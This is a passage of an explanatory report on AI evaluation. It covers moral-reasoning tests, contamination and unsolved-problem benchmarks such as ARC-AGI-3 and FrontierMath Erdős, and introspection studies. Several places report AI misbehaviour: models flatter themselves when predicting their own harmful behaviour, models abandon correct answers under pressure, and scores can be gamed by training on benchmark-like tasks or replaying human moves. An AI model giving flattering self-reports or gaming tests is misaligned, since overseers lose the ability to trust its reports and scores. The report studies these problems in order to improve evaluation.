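A model that condemns the first version and accepts the second has responded to a relevant difference, but the pair doesn't show which one, because the versions differ in whether they involve sex, secrecy and the son's consent. A tester could separate sex from secrecy by adding a version in which the donation goes through the clinic but the son never finds out, and another in which the father and the wife have sex with the son's agreement. A model that responds only to the word "intercourse" would accept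 the secret donation, and one that responds only to secrecy would accept the sex the son agreed to.

According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues want a range of details that testers can substitute into each question, some morally relevant and some not. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent system should change its answer for the party but not for the day. Tests need both types of change because a model could pass a test of only relevant changes by always changing its answer, or a test of only irrelevant changes by never changing it.

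### Hiding what matters among what doesn't

Most published moral tests don't require the model to pick out the morally relevant facts, an ability that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call moral sensitivity. In *Beyond Verdicts*, they surveyed 69 papers that tested language models on ethics. Almost all used scenarios that included only the morally relevant facts. By their count, only one paper gave the models an unfiltered stream of information.

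Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested moral sensitivity in two experiments. The first used 12 scenarios from published datasets, and the second used 12 unpublished ones with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details included. Six models and some ordinary people identified the relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a verdict, and said what else they would want to know. In each experiment, almost 600 other people then compared the written answers in pairs without being told which came from a model.

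Kilov and colleagues reported the results as log-odds (β). The percentages below are the estimated probabilities, 1/(1 + e^−β), that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the human one when asked which better identified the relevant features. A dash means the difference from the human answers wasn't statistically significant.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
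| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did significantly worse than people at anything on the published scenarios. On the new ones, three models did worse than people at identifying what mattered, but none differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching a verdict. Kilov and colleagues conclude that tests using the usual scenarios overestimate moral skill because they don't require models to decide what is relevant.

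That may be right, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the irrelevant details. The new scenarios also had plainer language, were absent from training text, and sometimes lacked information that the reader needed. Different people wrote the human answers used for comparison, and Kilov and colleagues chose the best one for each scenario. Most of the assessors lived in the United States and Canada in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second. To isolate the effect, the same assessors would need to compare answers to each scenario with and without the irrelevant details.

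Professional philosophers' results on the new scenarios are another reason for caution. Assessors rated their answers no significantly better than ordinary people's on any question. Perhaps philosophers have no advantage with everyday cases. But if the assessors couldn't recognise expert moral reasoning, their preferences may have had more to do with style, which Kilov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

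### Changes that should make no difference

More recent experiments have mostly tested whether models keep their answers when nothing relevant has changed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotional context irrelevant to the moral question. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), the added context could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

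An even smaller change is to swap the order of two options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or not hurting people. The six sets of descriptions differed in how serious the violations were, and the models saw the pairs in each set in both orders. The researchers then checked whether each model's choices were transitive. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C for its choices to fit any ranking of the principles.

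Reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles, or how the choices failed to form a ranking, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and second from the bottom in reverse. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

This criterion is strict because seven principles make 21 pairs, and a change in the verdict on any one counts against the model. If each verdict had an independent 9% chance of changing, the results would differ in 1 − 0.91²¹ = 86% of sets, close to the 87% that Wasson and colleagues found. So the models may have given the same verdict on most pairs. Grok's near-complete reversal is more worrying than the overall figure.

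Wasson and colleagues also ran all five models with reasoning switched off and measured the probability of each option at the first word of the answer. This avoids sampling each answer many times, but models can reach different conclusions when they reason before answering. The results are therefore evidence about quick judgements by recent models and may not apply to how people normally use them.

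They also found that pooling each model's choices over all the sets and both orders made four of the five models appear to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A benchmark that reports only an average could credit a model with stable values that it doesn't show in any one set.

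### When a lower score has another explanation

The main objection to all these tests is that a model can do worse on a changed problem without having copied anything. The changed problem may be harder or badly worded, or the model may assume that the questioner made a mistake. Somebody who reads the altered surgeon riddle quickly might think it was a garbled version of the original and answer "his mother" to be helpful.

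The easiest problem to deal with is that the model may assume the change is an error. The tester can state that the change is deliberate, as Wu and colleagues effectively did by spelling out the new rule in every prompt, and then use a comprehension check to test whether the model understood it. If the mistakes disappear once the model is told that the riddle is altered, it could already solve the new version. It may still tend to skim, which could matter in practice but is a different fault from lacking the skill.

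To control for difficulty, the designer can add a third version that is about as hard as the changed problem but has no famous answer. For the surgeon riddle, this could be a plain question about a car crash and a nurse who turns out to be the victim's cousin. A model that answers this version correctly but fails the altered riddle was probably misled by the original. Comparing common with uncommon changes also helps control for difficulty, as when Wu and colleagues compared base 16 with base 11.

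Some changes to a familiar problem add a step. Many musicians, for example, play a well-known tune in an unusual key by recalling it in the usual key and then shifting every note. A model that does the same has to do the original task and then the extra step, so it will make more mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest that relying on this route may indicate that the model has overfitted to the usual key, since it could have learned the tune as a pattern of intervals. But musicians who transpose in two steps can play the tune in any key, so it would be odd to conclude that they lack the skill.

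People make such mistakes too. Wasson and colleagues note that changing the order of the options can reverse people's moral choices. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse at unfamiliar tasks under time pressure, but not if they had enough time to think and revise. They didn't test this. A fair comparison would give people and models the same changed items and vary how long each may work on them. If people recover with more time and the model doesn't, difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's errors well. If both recover, the original gap was mostly due to effort.

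Sometimes low scores are the fault of the scoring. RIET Lab tested twelve frontier models on applying moral principles and found that output format and task framing accounted for much of their low scores. Haas and colleagues, quoted in UAB Reporter, found that models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they were multiple choice or asked for a brief open answer. These findings are another reason to keep the format the same within a pair and then repeat the whole comparison in a different format.

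Zhu and Lazar make the most detailed case that moral tests underestimate models. MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, compares each model's free-form analysis with a list of points that philosophers wrote for the same dilemma. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the list, as the philosophers had.

| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in the model's list | Score for free-form analysis |
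|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models clearly knew more than they put into their free-form answers, so the original scores partly reflected what the prompt asked for. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke MoReBench's own rule about how general the items should be, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

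But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better at writing lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This could mean that even small models are good at identifying moral considerations, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or that the task doesn't require much moral skill. A model could write a long list of considerations that apply to most dilemmas, such as honesty, consent and the effects on third parties, and each match would raise its score while the extras wouldn't lower it. Comparing each model's list with the philosophers' points for a different dilemma would show how much a generic list can capture. If the scores were still about 80%, a high score on the original dilemma would be almost no evidence that the model had understood it.

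### Whether the right behaviour is enough

Suppose a model changes its answer when something relevant changes, ignores irrelevant changes, understands the altered rules, and does as well as people given the same amount of time. Some researchers would still deny that it has the skill, because they think having a skill depends on how the system produces its answers.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that a benchmark is invalid if a system without the intended mechanism can pass it, or if it can't identify a system that has the mechanism. This resembles task validity, but with a mechanism in place of a skill. On this view, designers should define the ability, then work out what kind of system could have it, before writing the test. Otherwise, developers will optimise systems for the test, and people will gradually come to treat passing it as the ability itself.

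Changed problems answer part of this criticism. Kalaitzidis objects that benchmarks with a single fixed family of tasks can't show whether a system's competence depends on the context, and matched pairs address this by varying the conditions. The harder objection is that a system with the mechanism and one that only approximates it may behave identically under all the conditions a benchmark covers and differ only outside them, which no finite set of pairs can rule out.

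A functionalist would reply that nothing is missing, because what makes something a belief or an ability is the role it plays, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to. What the system is made of doesn't matter. If a system responds to consent as a moral consideration in every case where consent matters, and combines it properly with harm and honesty, then on this view it really does take consent into account, just as a calculator that gets every sum right really does add.

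The standard counterexample is the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one each time. It behaves intelligently but does no thinking. Many functionalists can agree that it doesn't think, because they care about how internal states interact as well as the output, and a lookup table has no internal states of the right kind. For them, behaviour under changed conditions is evidence about the inner organisation, and it can be strong evidence because storing answers quickly becomes impractical. A dilemma with 20 details that may each be present or absent has more than a million (2²⁰) versions, and a model can't have read the answers to all of them.

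Part of the dispute is about what "competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. No test of answers to dilemmas could show otherwise. The definition used by Haas and colleagues requires only that the output be based on relevant considerations. One natural reading of "based on" is that the output would have been different if those considerations had been, which is what matched pairs test. Wasson and colleagues say of their own test that a process with no moral content could still produce transitive choices, so transitivity is necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

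The rest of the dispute is about prediction. Haas and colleagues want evidence of competence partly because they think it best indicates whether a model will keep behaving well at scale. Kalaitzidis accepts a similar standard and says that the whole approach should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in truly novel conditions at least as well. Researchers could therefore take two systems that pass the same matched pairs by different mechanisms and put both into situations that neither the tests nor the training covered. If only one fails, the tests missed a difference that matters. If both keep succeeding, it is hard to say what practical difference the mechanism makes. The worked example in *The Evaluation Trap* is an audit of a written proposal for a system that learns autonomously, so that experiment remains to be done.

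## Tasks that have no existing solution to copy

An altered riddle reveals copying only if the tester knows which answer the model has memorized. For most tasks the tester can't know this, because developers seldom publish their training text. The tester can instead set tasks whose answers could not have been in that text.

Contamination means that a system has seen test items or their answers, either in training or during the test. Cutting off network access keeps an agent from finding answers online during a run, but nothing the tester does at that point can remove an answer from the model's training.

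Contamination also comes in degrees, and Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take this point from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one extreme, the model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques, as people do in much of their research. A test should rule out the first but should not treat the second as copying.

### Four ways to leave nothing to copy

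The simplest precaution is to use tasks written after the model's training ended. A software bug reported in September can't be in training data that stop in June. This protection is temporary, because the next model's training data may include both the bug and its fix. The tester also has to trust the developer's stated cutoff date, and a new task may closely resemble an old one.

A private test set can last longer than a published one. But most leading models run on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions to the company being tested. A developer may also have funded the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a web page on the research group's mathematics benchmarks, OpenAI funded the original problem set and is so far the only buyer of the programs that check answers to a later set. Neither fact shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but anyone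 reading its scores has to trust that it didn't.

A program that generates tasks from rules can write new items for every test, so keeping the items secret matters less. GSM-Symbolic did this with templates for school mathematics. But all the items come from the same rules, so a developer who has the program, or can write a similar one, can train a model on millions of items like those in the test.

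The last option is to use problems that nobody has solved. This is the strongest protection against copying, but the tester has no answer key and may not know whether a problem can be solved. If the problems are very hard, nearly every system will score zero.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If tasks have dates, a tester can estimate contamination by comparing a model's scores on tasks written before and after its training cutoff. In this invented example, an older model finished training before any of the tasks existed.

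| | 200 tasks from before the new model's cutoff | 100 tasks from after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Older model | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

The standard error of the new model's drop is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.056,

or 5.6 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 7 to 29 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

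The later tasks may simply be harder, though. Neither group was in the older model's training data, and its score still dropped by 10 points, which is an estimate of the difference in difficulty. That leaves 18 − 10 = 8 points for contamination. If the errors in the two drops are independent, the 95% interval around this figure is about 16 points either way. The true effect could therefore be zero, and the tester would need many more tasks to find out.

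A model may score reliably higher on older tasks than on later ones without having copied answers. In software tasks, for example, it may know the older version of the code better, which is useful knowledge. The comparison can also miss contamination when later tasks are near copies of earlier ones, because remembered answers then raise both scores and leave little gap between them.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

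A recently written task doesn't necessarily require anything new. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to make every task unfamiliar. They are based on François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines general intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills rather than performance at any particular task. By this definition, a program that plays chess brilliantly after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after an afternoon.

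Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that test this kind of learning. At each turn, the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo a move or click a cell. The agent learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

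*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one of the public games. Small patterned tiles indicate which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and in later levels some controls change several tiles at once. Players have to work out these rules by clicking.

The designers banned numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge from text should be of little use. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals. The designers also accepted a level only if random play solved it no more than once in 10,000 tries. The opening levels were exempt because they teach the player how the game works.

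To check that the games were different, the designers looked for a single program that solved two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they found one, they treated the games as too similar. This test is lenient. If the shortest solution to each game is 100 lines of code, the pair counts as too similar only if a program of 100 lines or fewer solves both. Two games that share 80 lines and need 120 in total would therefore count as distinct.

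### How people set the standard

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. The final benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for models that run on their developers' computers, and 55 fully private games for ARC Prize's own competition.

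The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but it based the estimate on the official gameplay logs.

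An agent gets credit for a level only if it completes it, and loses credit for using more actions than people did. The score for one level is

S = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the one in the middle. It caps the credit for beating this baseline, so one clever exploit can't dominate the average.

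Later levels count for more. For a game with five levels, the score is

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅) / 15,

with zero for any level the agent doesn't complete. Suppose an agent finishes the first level at human pace, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the second and third, and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. A further cap prevents fast play on easy levels from making up for unfinished ones.

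Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can consider a thousand plans before each move without losing any points, so the score measures how much experience with the game the agent needs, not how much computation.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly in 2026, as the table shows. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

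| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's minimal harness | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's minimal harness | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's minimal harness | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard, the minimal harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% because it failed to finish most levels, not because the scoring formula is harsh. ARC Prize stops an agent when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so an agent that finished every level just within the limit would still score about (1/5)² = 4%.

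When a model fails a task with hidden rules, the failure alone doesn't show whether it couldn't discover the rules or couldn't apply them. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games about discovery, includes runs in which the model receives the rules. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed one of the games even with the rules, so discovering them was not its only difficulty in that game.

Astra reached its best scores without much trial and error. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

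However, people still cost far less. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Whether Astra acquires skills efficiently therefore depends on which resource the evaluator measures.

### Does the model or the harness supply the skill?

Astra's two September scores come from the same model and the same games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarises a long history instead of discarding the oldest part (compaction).

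OpenAI argued in July that the official harness discarded too much of GPT-5.6 Sol's context. It said the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history can hold at most about 42 frames. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

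Neither feature includes hints about the games, so neither supplies answers to copy, but other harnesses do. To show that public scores are easy to fake, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games purely by imitation, replaying moves that people made.

Harnesses built by researchers who have studied some of the games are harder to judge. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. On the first game, the researchers' knowledge may have supplied part of the skill.

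TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. So better memory between moves helped more than extra reasoning before each one. But the headline goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory features, even on the easier public games. The high score needed both a strong model and a harness that preserved its memory between moves, and there is no meaningful way to divide the credit between them.

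It is also unclear which feature of the Provider Adapter mattered more, because ARC Prize turned on both together. If reasoning is off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, which suggests that access to a longer history had most of the effect. Running each feature separately would test this explanation.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model uses the same interface. The Provider Adapter score better reflects what customers get when they use a model with its developer's own memory features. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

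Another way to keep human engineers' skill out of the score is to have the model write the harness. In October 2026, Lehmann and Vahdati reported an experiment in which models did this 27 times. Each model built a harness, received records of how it performed on five public games, and revised it twice without human help. The researchers then evaluated every version on the other 20 public games.

The harnesses' scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect, so some models could do the engineering that people had done for earlier systems. Revising the harnesses was less successful. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the five games the models had learned from, but by only 2.80 on the other 20, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. The 5.62-point difference measures overfitting, and its interval excludes zero.

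The 20 games were held out only from the revisions. They had been public since March, so a recent model could have been trained on them. According to ARC Prize (2026), an entrant in its 2026 competition, which uses hidden games, had a similar problem and found that scores on public games were not a reliable guide to the leaderboard.

### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that had no known solution when its designers chose them in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. He selected 68 conjectures that were difficult and interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

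An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The checking program also confirms that the agent proved the original statement and added no assumptions. This allows grading without an answer key, but a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean, so a pass is much stronger evidence than a fail.

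Earlier benchmarks of open problems avoided formal proofs by asking for something that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph. Most open problems don't have this form. The First Proof project instead used ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but never published. AI systems earned at least one passing grade on seven of them.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The agents had no network access, but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

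Astra proved that if you add every pair in a set of n different whole numbers, the number of different primes dividing these sums must grow faster than log n. It also disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs.

OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the evaluators tracked its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. They later recalculated the costs and excluded a third result, the disproof of a conjecture from 1931, because it had cost $405, which was over budget. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra brought its total to five conjectures. All the attempts cost a total of over $220,000.

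Astra couldn't have reproduced complete solutions to these problems, because none existed. Its repeated attempts are some further evidence that it wasn't reciting. It disproved the graph conjecture six times, using what seemed on a first reading to be three distinct arguments, whereas a model that had memorized one proof would probably have repeated it. The solutions may still contain no important new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method that everybody had missed.

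The set is already becoming less useful for testing future models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a published cutoff later than June, so these solutions did not affect any of the scores. For later models, Epoch AI proposes to remove problems solved before the model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. But if it removed all 17, Astra would lose both of its successes, and all five original models would score zero on the remaining 51.

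### New items of a familiar kind

A model can practise on thousands of games similar to a hidden one without ever seeing the hidden game itself. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could arrange this. A model generates tasks in the style of a benchmark, attempts them, checks its solutions with a program, and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, little in the hidden test may be unfamiliar to the model.

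The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use static grid puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC tasks use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC material, but much weaker evidence of mass practice, because public ARC puzzles had been online since 2019.

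For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. It also aims to keep specially trained systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect companies' training data. Anthropic had not explained Claude Opus 5's jump to 30%, but The Decoder suggested targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

A score can't by itself separate practised kinds of game from new ones. If q is the share of hidden games that belong to a practised kind, then

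score = q × (score on practised kinds) + (1 − q) × (score on new kinds).

A model that scores 60% might solve 60% of both the practised and the new kinds of game, or it might solve every game of a practised kind and no others. A score near 100% is more informative. If 90% of the hidden games were of practised kinds, Astra would still need to solve about 99% of the other 10% to score 99.9% overall. So either practice covered almost every kind of game in the hidden set, or Astra can handle new kinds too.

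To distinguish these possibilities, designers should hold out whole kinds of task as well as individual items. They could sort the hidden games by how much solution code each shares with the public games, then check whether scores fall as the overlap shrinks.

A model that has learned to explore unknown games by practising on a million generated ones has acquired a skill rather than imitated a solution, and people also bring years of experience with games to the test centre. But Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system acquires skills, and counting moves in the final game leaves out the practice before it. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that it can work out the rules of a new grid game, but weaker evidence that it learns efficiently in general.

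Testing agents in very different settings helps support a broader claim about their skill. In *Running the Gauntlet*, Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced GauntletBench, a web-based test of agents in unfamiliar environments. They argue that agents do well on existing benchmarks partly because most of these use popular applications and fairly simple tasks. They also report large gaps between agents and people in following events over time, understanding graphics and reasoning in three dimensions.

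These gaps don't show how much unfamiliarity matters, because the test also requires abilities that other benchmarks barely test. Giving agents the same three-dimensional task in a popular program and an obscure one would isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. The paper appeared in June 2026, before Astra's release, so its results can't show whether Astra's ability to learn grid games carries over to other software. Astra's two Erdős results show that its advantage over earlier models extends beyond games, although OpenAI may also have given it plenty of practice at Lean proofs.

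## Tests of self-knowledge that human text cannot answer

Like the Erdős problems, questions about a model's own workings must have no existing answer to copy. People have written a great deal about noticing their thoughts and doubting their motives, and a model trained on this writing can describe an inner life fluently whether or not the description matches anything that happens inside it.

A model that describes itself correctly may only be repeating what it learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without examining its own structure. To rule this out, a tester needs a fact about the model that appears in no text and that the tester can check independently.

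### Cross-prediction

A model cannot learn from human text how it would respond to a new prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own responses better than an outside model that has studied its behaviour. In one comparison, Llama 70B was the target and GPT-4o was the outside model.

1. The researchers fine-tune Llama to answer questions about its own hypothetical responses. For example, they ask what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If Llama would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".
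2. They fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions, with answers based on what Llama would write.
3. Both models predict Llama's responses on types of task that neither saw in training.

The questions ask about a property of the response, such as its second character, because Llama could reproduce the whole response by ignoring the hypothetical framing. The models also have to answer without writing their reasoning.

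GPT-4o has information about Llama only from its behaviour, so if Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o does, it is probably using something that this behaviour doesn't reveal. The goggles test follows similar logic.

| Whose responses? | Predicted by Llama 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. If GPT-4o were just the better predictor, it would have been more accurate in both rows. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

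Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behaviour does. They took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where the fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's response, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

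However, the ability is narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. Even after fine-tuning, they couldn't predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

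Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation, in which the network works out what it would write and identifies the second character before producing any output. This would explain why the models fail on long responses. It would also make the ability less like introspection, because a person can predict her answer to a riddle by solving it, without observing her own mind.

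Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, meaning information that an observer couldn't get from the prompt alone. But they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own states, such as that it guessed an answer, rather than only using those states to produce the answer.

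### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

Cross-prediction used short responses and models fine-tuned for the task. But people usually want to know about broader tendencies, such as whether a model will lie under pressure, and they usually just ask the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared how 12 models predicted they would behave with how they behaved in nine evaluations. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects.

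The main control was to ask models the same question about "capable AI agents in general". When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. Their predictions about AI agents in general did about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35, but this comparison is a little unfair because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison is between how well one model's answers match its own behaviour and how well they match other models' behaviour. Those correlations were 0.27 and 0.25.

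These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because none would have distinctive behavior on which to test its self-knowledge. The models were nearly alike in the evaluation of factual knowledge, where they did poorly on the same subjects. But they differed widely on DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias, and the two questions again did equally well, each with a correlation of 0.26.

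The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence about that model.

Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour could improve their predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly reflected their earlier behaviour. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by testing predictions against the fine-tuned model's responses.

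### Preferences that appear in no text

Researchers can also create the fact they ask about. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products for fictional characters. Gregor Samsa might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. They set the importance of each attribute at random and showed the model only the resulting choices. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked the model how much each attribute mattered.

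Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it could report how it chose. Early in training, its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences implied by its choices. The correlation later reached 0.83, although the training had never included a report. Smaller models in the same family learned to make the choices but never learned to report accurately how they made them.

This design rules out human writing as the source of the answer, but not the fine-tuning data. Anyone could work out Samsa's preferences from the training choices with a simple regression. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes facts that a stronger model could derive from the training data, so an accurate report here need not be introspective.

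Atkinson and colleagues tested whether models' reports come from the same process as their choices. They measured how much each part of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't. But the accurate reporters were all built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and the others on the earlier one, so this difference, taken alone, could reflect longer training rather than faithful reporting.

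### Concept injection

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, altered a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, and asked whether it noticed. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations when the prompt was "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while the model answered a different prompt, in which he explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

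Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- **Internality:** the model didn't infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the network registered something about its state before reporting it, and didn't just turn the state into words.

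Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought at all, and counted a success only if it claimed detection before naming the right concept. The order matters because injecting the concept "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread". If the question were "What are you thinking about?", the model could start with "I am thinking about" and then write the word that the injection had made more likely.

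| Models | Success with an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% at the best setting | None in 100 trials |
| Older Claude models released to the public | Lower | None in 100 trials |
| Versions trained to avoid refusals | Mixed | Sometimes frequent |
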